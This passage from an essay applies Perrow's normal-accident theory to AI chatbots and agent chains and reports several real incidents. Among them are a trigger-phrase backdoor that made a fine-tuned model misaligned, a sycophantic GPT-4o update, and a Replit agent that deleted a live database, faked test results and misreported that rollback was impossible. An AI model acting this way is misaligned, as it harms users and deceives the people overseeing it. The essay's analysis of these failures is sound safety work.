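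In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the insecure code also did not have it when the user in each example had asked for the code for a computer security class, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. Its other answers then became misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

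Other groups soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. They also found it in a model with only half a billion parameters, which is further evidence that a model doesn't need to be huge to have hidden connections. Researchers at OpenAI reproduced it too, and found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

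All these teams used deliberately harmful data, and Betley's team saw a lower rate on a larger, preregistered set of questions. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its own polite emails probably has little to fear from this effect. The experiments show that training on one subject can change behaviour on another in a direction few people would have guessed, but not how often ordinary retraining does this.

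### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a less dramatic problem of this kind with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

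OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was developed. For each update, teams often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. Late in training, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

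Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

The automated tests before launch generally gave good results, as did a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

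The user trial had a flaw that OpenAI's account only partly describes. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the same kind of rating had just become a reward in training. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would naturally do well in a trial that counted them. In Perrow's terms, this is a common-mode connection between training and its safety check, because both relied on user ratings and a fault in those ratings could affect both.

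The update fits Perrow's description of a system accident quite closely, with two reservations. First, OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and it reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Second, its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its testers had raised a concern. Part of the failure was therefore an ordinary management decision to trust the numbers over the testers, and a different decision could have prevented it.

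### Three faults in Claude, August 2025

The trouble in the GPT-4o case came from training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a month of trouble with its Claude models when nobody had retrained them. The faults were in the equipment that runs the models, which corresponds to step 4 of the shop's sequence.

The first began on 5 August, when the router started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. This affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers misrouted many more, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period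 had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 per cent.

The second fault was simpler. On 25 August engineers deployed a wrong setting to servers that use Google's AI chips, and the models occasionally produced a Thai or Chinese character in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious error in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

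The third fault had a longer history. To choose each token, the system calculates the probability of every candidate and picks from the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list, and they added a workaround. The token vanished because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so the steps could produce different top-ranked tokens. In late August 2025, the engineers fixed that mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on.

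Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers may read users' conversations, so the engineers couldn't see many of the failed answers they needed. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine traffic change.

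Anthropic published its diagnosis in stages. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that on 9 September Anthropic announced it had fixed two more bugs, having already reported one that affected its Opus models for 56.5 hours. Three days later, the company updated its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), to list another affected model.

Only part of this counts as interactive complexity. The wrong setting was a simple component failure. The third fault is a much better example, because a repair exposed a bug that an older repair had been hiding. The routing error falls between the two because it was an ordinary mistake until an unrelated change made it about twenty times as common. The three faults didn't cause one another, but their symptoms were mixed together, as happens when a chemical plant's heat exchanger fails.

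Both accounts come from the companies at fault, which may prefer to blame an unlucky combination of subtle faults because that sounds better than poor testing. The reactor firm, by contrast, blamed the operators and a single valve. But both software companies admitted to poor testing, and the technical detail in Anthropic's account would be hard to invent. The design scores fit the two cases fairly well, especially the scores for indirect information and interacting controls.

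### The reader as slack

A bad answer to the kettle question has no effect until somebody acts on it. This makes the chatbot loosely coupled, even though its six steps take only seconds, with no person involved between them.

| Perrow's attribute | Why the chatbot is loosely coupled | What would tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | A customer can act on the answer tomorrow | A deadline, such as the last hour for returns |
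| Order of steps | A customer can check the receipt first and ask afterwards | A fixed script that everyone has to follow |
| Alternative methods | The shop has a telephone line and a printed policy | Closing the telephone line to save money |
| Slack in resources | Staff can take over a conversation | Fewer staff, because the chatbot handles most questions |
| Buffers | A customer may notice that an answer is absurd | Customers who have stopped checking |
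| Substitutions | The shop can go back to an earlier version of the model | Instructions so closely fitted to one model that no other works well |

The provider has some slack too. OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong, changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid breaking something else. Anthropic's faults lasted for weeks. A nuclear plant that malfunctioned for that long without anyone understanding why would have suffered far more damage, whereas Claude's users mostly got worse answers and complained.

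But readers provide slack only if they have time, some reason to doubt the answer, a way to check it and the authority to stop. A shop can usually provide a way to check and the authority to stop, but readers' doubt tends to fade. Defense One (2026) reported Wharton research which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

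Sycophancy weakens the same safeguard more directly. Defense One also described a Princeton paper which found that flattering chatbots give users false confidence. Unlike a wrong answer about a kettle, an answer that encourages an angry or distressed person to act at once damages the judgement that was supposed to catch the error, so the coupling may be quite tight for that person.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

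A case with much higher stakes arose in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, when an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the account given by CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined public material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at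 the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it and found the error. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, they stopped the operation before anything happened at sea, and the ship sailed on.

The evidence is thin in places. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional command that had supplied the intelligence answered its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. Ynetnews credits "officials" with catching the mistake, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits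 more experienced analysts.

If the sources are right, the episode provides little evidence about interactive complexity. Chatbots are well known to make things up, and the error went from analyst to report to commanders along the normal route for intelligence. If it had ended in a battle, Perrow would probably have classed it as a component-failure accident, because any designer of such a process could have anticipated the sequence.

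The incident is much more informative about coupling. Several people stood between the chatbot and the ship, and any of them could have paused. The analyst read the output first and missed the mistake. The standard format then removed the best reason for doubt by making the output look like an ordinary intelligence report, so the commanders' trust was reasonable given what they could see. Slack remained only because officials could still go back to the underlying intelligence and call off the operation. The published accounts don't say how many hours passed between the report and the check, which we would need to know to judge how close the operation came to going ahead.

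More readers in the chain might not have helped, since each might have assumed that an earlier one had checked. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before people act on it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a person familiar with military policy who said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

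### Where this kind of deployment falls

A model built into a product belongs in the complex, loosely coupled corner of the chart if a person reads its output and can ignore it. Bianchi and colleagues also put the AI of 2022 there, but their reason is weaker now that chaining models is common. A person's ability to ignore the output keeps the coupling loose even when models are chained. The complexity score is less secure than the coupling score, because the evidence for it comes partly from two companies' accounts of their own mistakes.

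Catastrophic potential varies enormously within this corner of the chart. The shop's chatbot, which gives advice about kettles, may be almost the same product as the analyst's chatbot, which nearly led to an armed team boarding a Chinese ship.

Several changes would move a product to the left, towards linear interactions. A shop can give the chatbot fewer sources to draw on and record the exact text that went into each answer. It can also keep the same version of a model until it has tested the next one, though it may miss fixes for known faults in the meantime. Developers can test their training changes together as well as separately, and judge the result by a signal they didn't train on. Extra safeguards don't always help. A second filter may catch more bad replies, but it can also interact with the other controls.

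Moving up the chart, towards tight coupling, is easier and often happens without anyone deciding on it. For example, an office may start pasting a chatbot's answers into documents without saying where they came from, which gives readers less reason to check for errors. The biggest move of this kind is to let the model act with no one reading its output, as agents do.

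## Agents chained to tools: how much time is left to intervene

The shop's chatbot became an agent when it gained permission to issue refunds. The model inside it still only produces text, so other software has to move the money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this software the harness. It turns the model's output into an action and feeds the result back to the model as new input.

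Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model outputs a line in a fixed format that names the order database as the tool to use and gives an order number. The harness detects the format, runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs a line that names the payment tool and an amount of £40, and the harness sends the money. The harness adds a note that the payment succeeded, and the loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished. Nobody reads the payment request before the money is sent unless the shop has set the harness to wait for approval at that step.

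As in the chatbot's conversations, an early mistake, such as a misread order date, stays in the text that every later turn builds on. In a chain of agents, the mistake also passes from one agent to the next. One agent may sort complaints, a second decide on refunds and a third order replacement stock. The third sees only a summary such as "customer entitled to a new kettle", which looks the same whether it was based on the warranty or a guess.

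Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as an export of the list, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list, and a person finally had to end the search. The only damage was wasted time, but the error had spread through a file, without any agent sending a message, which is the kind of hidden connection that Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

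### Coupling in the refund chain

| Perrow's attribute | In a typical refund chain | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | A refund leaves seconds after the model's output | The payment provider holds refunds until the next morning |
| Order of steps | Each agent needs the previous one's result, though it can vary its own steps | Saved results between stages, so that staff can restart any of them |
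| Alternative methods | Staff can issue refunds by hand, if they still know how | Staff keep handling a share of the refunds |
| Slack in resources | The agents work all night and the staff do not | A limit on refunds per hour |
| Buffers | Only the safeguards that someone set up in advance | A copy of the order system on which agents work first |
| Substitutions | Another model may respond differently to the same instructions | Instructions that the shop has tested on two models |

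Coupling in the second row is looser than it would be on a production line. If the order database is down, an agent may find the order number in an old email and carry on. This flexibility is useful, but it adds complexity because the improvised route may bypass a safeguard that the designers put on the usual one.

A chain of agents differs most from an office full of people in its buffers. A clerk who had to issue 3,000 refunds in one night would wonder why, even if nobody had asked them to watch for that. Perrow called this a buffer available by luck. A chain of agents has few such buffers, so the shop has to plan its safeguards in advance.

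### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability p to the power n. With 20 steps at 99 per cent, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, extend the sum to 100 steps, where success falls to 36.6 per cent. (They work for Lyzr, a company that sells agents, and they propose having several models vote on each step.)

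Suppose the shop adds a check after every step that catches and corrects nine errors in ten. The error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the chain succeeds about 98 per cent of the time (0.999²⁰). A single check at the end that catches and repairs nine out of ten failed chains gives about the same result, cutting failures from 18 per cent to 1.8 per cent. For a chain that drafts a report, the single check is probably better because it runs once instead of twenty times. For the refund chain it is nearly useless, since it finds the wrong refund after the money has gone. The formula doesn't include time, so it doesn't capture this difference.

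Independence is also a poor assumption. The formula underestimates success when an agent can recover from an error, for example by repeating a failed search. Errors can also share a cause. Suppose the agents misread an ambiguous help page in 1 per cent of cases, and each misreading spoils all 20 steps. Each step is still right 99 per cent of the time, but the whole chain now succeeds 99 per cent of the time instead of 82 per cent.

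Failures are now rarer but much worse. A failed chain contains 20 wrong steps that agree with one another, whereas independent errors would usually leave only one, which may look odd beside the other 19. A checking agent that relies on the same help page may approve all 20, so a check that catches nine in ten ordinary errors might catch none of these. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to share a misreading.

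Reid and colleagues report that Barrak studied a chain with one agent to plan, one to execute and one to criticise. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

### Studies of agent teams

The best-known collection of such failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They gathered 1,642 traces, which are step-by-step records of runs, from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents. They read 150 traces closely to develop a list of failure types, known as MAST, then used a language model to label most of the collection. MAST has 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent.

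Those rates are out of date because they come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation. A failure usually means a wrong or unfinished answer on a test task, which harms no one. The failure types may stay relevant longer than the rates. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to remove all of them, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed" (quoted by Patel and colleagues). That is close to Perrow's view of nuclear plants. But the list of types depends on how engineers build the team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that when each agent keeps its own private records, three of the 14 types have no counterpart and several new types appear.

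*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST list to newer models. Incorrect verification, where an agent checks something and gets the check wrong, was the failure type that best separated failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83 and 43 per cent with Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap is to be expected, because a run that ends in a wrong answer is likely to contain a check that should have caught it. But the rates are high even among successful runs, so it looks optimistic to assume that a check catches nine errors in ten.

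Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied much larger teams, of 8 to 512 agents, and recorded over 1.5 million interactions. They started from each claim that an agent made and counted everything the agents then did with it, such as delegating part of the work, revising the claim, contradicting it or merging it with others. They called each such tree of activity a cascade. Most cascades stayed small, but a few grew very large, and the sizes roughly followed this rule:

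P(x) ∝ x^(−α) · e^(−x/c)

Here x is the size of a cascade, α sets how quickly cascades become rarer as they get larger, and c is the size at which limits on memory and budget start to cut them off. For total activity, α was about 2.2, so a cascade of 200 events is only about five times as rare as one of 100 when both are well below c. The largest cascade had 1,320 events. Larger teams had larger maximum cascades. In the fitted trend, the maximum grows about 34-fold when team size grows 64-fold.

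These are cascades of activity, not of errors, and a large one may be a productive search for an answer. But 68 per cent of the runs with the most intense activity failed. Hard tasks probably cause both more argument and more failure, so the cascades may not have caused the failures. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Venkatesh and Cui made the agents merge their results whenever new branches got too far ahead. Success rates rose, most of all where the imbalance had been worst. The heavy tail is itself a problem for a person supervising such a team, who may have time to follow an average cascade but will not keep up with the largest ones.

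### Detection time and harm time

None of these studies measured how long a person would have had to step in. There is slack if the time people need to notice and stop a fault (the detection time) is shorter than the time the fault takes to do irreversible harm (the harm time).

Suppose the refund agent starts issuing wrong refunds at 10 p.m. and staff arrive at 8 a.m. If the payment provider sends each refund immediately, irreversible harm starts within seconds and reaches 3,000 refunds by morning. If the provider sends them in a batch at 9 a.m., staff have an hour to cancel them all, and the same error costs almost nothing. The shop could instead shorten the time it takes to detect the error. At 300 refunds an hour, an alarm set to go off at the fiftieth refund in any hour would sound after ten minutes, but someone would have to be awake to respond.

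Noticing a failure is often the slow part of intervening. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. A crash at least shows the program's owner that something is wrong, but a wrong refund produces the same confirmation as a right one. Stopping the agents takes time too. Reid and colleagues warn that if staff shut down a supervising agent, the agents it launched may keep running unseen.

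The time left to prevent harm depends mostly on the action the agent takes. An operator can't recall an email once a customer has read it, but can restore a deleted record for as long as a backup exists. A chain that mostly reads files may therefore be loosely coupled at every step except one, such as sending an email.

### Pausing, copying and undoing

Software engineers can make a good case that tight coupling comes from the choices of careless companies rather than from agents themselves, so agents don't belong next to nuclear plants on Perrow's chart. A reactor core keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down, but a paused agent usually does nothing. Engineers can also intervene in ways that are mostly impossible in a chemical plant. They can stop a chain at step 12, read the log, correct an instruction and restart from step 11. They can let the agents work on a copy of the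 order database and compare it with the original before accepting any changes, or rehearse a whole night of refunds without moving any money. If a payment request gets no answer, the harness can resend it with the same reference number so that the bank pays only once.

One of the most widely reported agent failures happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs, was building software with an agent from Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and produced fake data and test results. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent initially replied that a rollback would not work. Lemkin still recovered the data. Replit then separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only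 mode. These changes give users more slack without requiring a better model.

But a rollback loosens coupling only for people who know that it works, and Lemkin nearly didn't use his. Replit's guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out, but he seems to have believed at first that the data was gone. His information about the remedy came from the same agent that had caused the damage. NORAD staff could check a false warning against satellites and radar, and Lemkin's nearest equivalent was Replit's guide.

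Undoing an agent's mistake also destroys more legitimate work as time passes. Replit's rollback discards every change made after the chosen point, by people as well as by the agent. A shop that discovers an error on Thursday and restores Monday's database loses three days of genuine orders. A rollback also cannot undo effects outside the company's control, such as money sent to someone else's bank account or a leaked password. Some agents also do work that cannot wait. Reid and colleagues mention a trial at the Australian telecommunications company Telstra in which agents respond to network outages by moving critical applications to healthy equipment. Pausing such an agent halfway through could prolong the outage.

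The engineers are right that coupling is largely a design choice. It was partly a choice in nuclear power too, where rival steam generators gave operators very different amounts of time to respond. Companies buy agents to work fast and unattended, so they have a commercial reason to choose tight coupling. Perrow's chart describes systems as people actually run them, so being able to build a more loosely coupled agent helps only the companies that do so.

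### Two disputes at Amazon

Reporters have linked outages at Amazon to AI coding tools, though Amazon disputes much of what they wrote. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report on the earlier case, from December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and that Kiro's solution was to delete and recreate something, which led to a 13-hour interruption. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to review their changes.

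Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, namely misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. It says the event affected only a service that shows customers their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the report of a second cloud outage "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

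This dispute is mostly about whether to blame the agent or the person who gave it too much access. The answer hardly changes how tightly coupled the system was, because either way the permissions were wide enough for one mistake to take down a live service. It hardly changes the type of accident either. A senior employee quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If they were foreseeable, Perrow would have called this a component failure.

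The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one that lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents over several months, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved code written by AI, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

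Even on Amazon's account of the wiki case, an agent's output became a premise, this time for an engineer who could have caught the error but passed it on. In a statement quoted in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company said its systems had let the mistake have "broader impact than it should have". This fairly describes tight coupling, though Amazon says AI was not the cause. The manager in charge planned to add "controlled friction", a form of slack, to changes in the most critical parts of the site, according to internal documents that Roytburg cites from CNBC. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

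### Whether human approval adds slack

The obvious way to slow a chain down is to have a person approve each action. At the refund agent's worst-case rate of 300 refunds an hour, one reviewer would have 12 seconds for each. On an ordinary day nearly all the refunds would be fine, so the reviewer would soon learn that clicking "approve" is almost always right.

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when repeated approval requests wear reviewers down. Like the chatbot's readers, the reviewers stop checking and approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skill to judge the work at all. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through, so the approval step looks as if it is working. A company can test for the problem by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

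An early example of this habit involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six people between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner explained in a 1993 investigation that earlier models had physical devices that blocked a dangerous beam, whereas the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. When the software detected certain faults, it paused the treatment and displayed a code. The operator could continue by pressing one key, P, for "proceed". Pauses were common and usually meant nothing serious.

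In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the radiation therapy machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The patient had just received a massive overdose, but the screen indicated that he had received too little radiation. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine fired again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she couldn't see or hear that he was hurt. She had the authority to stop, but no reason to think that this pause was different from the others.

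Approval for an agent can work better than that, because the request comes before the first action and "refund £40 for order 1182" is much clearer than a numbered malfunction. Companies can also save people's attention for expensive or irreversible actions, as Reid and colleagues recommend, and let fixed rules handle the rest. But someone then has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and Perrow's theory is about combinations of failures that nobody anticipated. The reviewer also needs to see the order itself, because an agent that has misread it will write a plausible summary requesting the wrong refund.

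A reviewer who approves steps one at a time can also miss a fault in the whole. Each of the 3,000 refunds may look reasonable even if the total is alarming. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that in chains generally, checks on each component cannot replace a check on the system. A reviewer with 12 seconds per refund would struggle to check the whole system.

### From a working copy to a live system

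Chained agents belong on the complex side of the chart, further right than the chatbot. They have the chatbot's hidden interactions, plus shared files, loosely worded handoffs and routes the agents improvise. The AI Village and the studies of agent teams support this placement, though the evidence comes mostly from experiments and older models.

How tightly coupled AI agents are depends on what they are allowed to do. A team of agents that works on a copy, with a person who has time to examine the result before it goes live, is loosely coupled and sits near research and development firms on Perrow's chart. The same team moves into the tightly coupled corner with nuclear plants if it can send payments, messages or commands to live systems without effective review. An agent that acts directly on a system with good backups falls somewhere between the two, and is more loosely coupled the sooner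 its owners notice mistakes.

Companies already use agents at each of these levels. Reid and colleagues list coding tools that edit files and run commands, agents that coordinate work across a company's departments, and a Microsoft service that responds to incidents across an organisation's infrastructure. The incidents at Replit and Amazon show that some agents have had more power over live systems than anyone intended. These incidents are weaker evidence for Perrow's main prediction, because each seems to have had a fairly simple cause that a designer could have anticipated.

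## Many systems on the same few models

The shop's chatbot, a bank's fraud desk and a clinic's appointment system may all run on the same model. The three organisations have no dealings with one another, but they have a shared dependency, which is a model, provider or cloud service that many otherwise separate systems rely on.

A shared dependency can link them in two ways. The first is loss of service, where the provider's servers fail and all three tools stop at once. The second is shared behaviour, where the model keeps running but makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose an update makes it read 4/7 as 7 April instead of 4 July. The shop rejects returns that are within the deadline, the clinic expects patients on the wrong day and the bank queries genuine payments. People notice a loss of service within minutes, but the date error could go on for weeks because each organisation sees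 only its own few complaints and has no reason to suspect that the others have the same problem.

A widely used model is a common-mode connection, so a business that adopts one adds complexity immediately. The business becomes more tightly coupled only if it has no substitute ready.

Perrow went further in a draft article, *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2008), arguing that integrated software has more common modes, which makes it more complex, and that integration also "necessitates tight coupling". He was criticizing Microsoft for building applications into the core of Windows. The argument is plausible for Windows, because a customer can't easily replace one piece of it with a rival's. It doesn't automatically apply to a model that a firm rents over the internet and can stop renting.

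One of Perrow's examples is an unexpected link between Windows updates and the internet phone company Skype. Microsoft released Windows patches on a fixed day each month. By Perrow's account, so many Skype users downloaded them at the same time in August 2007 that they overloaded Skype's servers, which exposed a bug that had lain dormant for four years. Skype had 220 million subscribers and was down for two days.

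### Why another backup may add little

Safety engineers use the term common-cause failure when several items, such as a system and its backups, fail because of one shared cause. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides that cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a "coupling factor", which explains why several items were vulnerable to it. (Perrow uses "coupling" in a different sense.) Rausand's list of typical coupling factors includes the same software, procedures and staff.

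Suppose a firm has n models from different providers, and any one of them could do the job. Each is unavailable for a fraction q of the time, and b is the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting all of them. The chance that all n are down at once is approximately:

P(all fail) ≈ bq + ((1 − b)q)ⁿ

The term bq is the probability of an outage from a shared cause, and the rest is the probability that n separate failures coincide. If q = 0.05, each provider is down about 18 days a year, which would be very unreliable. Three such providers failing independently would all be down at once 0.000125 of the time, or about an hour a year. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the figure rises to about 0.0051, or 45 hours a year.

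| Number of providers | Hours a year with all down, b = 0 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| **2** | 22 | 26 | 62 |
| **3** | 1.1 | 5.4 | 45 |
| **4** | 0.05 | 4.4 | 44 |

With b at 0.1, paying for a fourth provider saves less than an hour a year. Finding and removing most of the shared causes of failure would save far more. Zio (2025) warned in a lecture that dependent failures still bring down modern systems despite their high redundancy, and that analysts who ignore these failures grossly underestimate the risk.

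An international standard for industrial safety equipment estimates b from a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions. The answers give values between 0.5 and 5 per cent for signal-processing units, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and the devices that act on the signals. The value for AI providers could easily fall outside those ranges.

The formula is also crude. It assumes that a cause disables either one item or all of them, never two out of three. It also assumes that items with a shared cause fail at the same time, but Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a damp room, which may all fail because of the humidity but months apart. And because the formula holds q constant, lowering b turns shared failures into separate ones, whereas a firm that moves a backup off an unreliable cloud service may eliminate some failures.

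### Two outages in the autumn of 2025

AI products depend on cloud services and networks as well as models. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure that began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon's cloud division. DynamoDB is a database that many of Amazon's other services use, and software finds it by looking up its address in the internet's directory. One program regularly made a new list of addresses. Three independent copies of a second program published the list, so that if one copy failed, the others could continue.

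That night one of the copies fell far behind and replaced a newer list with an old one. Another copy, which had just published the newest list, was deleting old ones, including the one the slow copy had put in place. This left the database's address blank, and the automatic system couldn't repair it.

Engineers found the problem within an hour and restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2.20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew its hold on each server every few minutes, and many holds had lapsed. There were so many to renew that the attempts expired before the system could finish, and the retries added to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the failure disrupted Amazon's video streaming and took the messaging service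 Signal down for hours.

This is close to a system accident in Perrow's sense, since programs meant to back each other up combined to erase the address. Some customers had slack. Those who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them, and servers that were already running stayed up. But some customers elsewhere depended on Virginia more than they probably realized. For about an hour and a half, users of Amazon's data-warehouse service in every region lost one way of signing in, because a defect made the service rely on a system in Virginia.

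Cloudflare's outage on 18 November had a simpler cause and hit AI companies more directly. The company's network delivers about 20 per cent of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that its software uses to tell people from bots. The file went out to every machine in the network and exceeded the software's size limit, which made the software fail. The outage began at 11.20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14.30, and everything worked by 17.06.

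ChatGPT was among the services affected, and Claude reportedly had problems too. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate models, but a business that kept one as a backup for the other may have lost both that morning. This kind of failure counts toward b, and nobody could have predicted it from a list of model providers.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again because a process rebuilt the file every five minutes, and each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database the process reached. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on someone else's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence.

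The fault caused both loss of service and shared behaviour. Machines with Cloudflare's newer software returned error pages. Machines with the older software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that block bots would have turned away many real people.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Engineers can usually end an outage with repairs. But a government can also make a provider withdraw a model, and repairs alone may not bring it back.

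Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it on 12 June. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Amazon researchers had reported a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government ordered Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted US organisations.

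Customers could still use Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, because the suspension covered only the two new models. Anthropic also said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that had worried the government. Anthropic had a motive to say this, since it wanted to show that Fable 5 posed no unusual danger, but if the claim was right, customers could have used those rival models for the same work.

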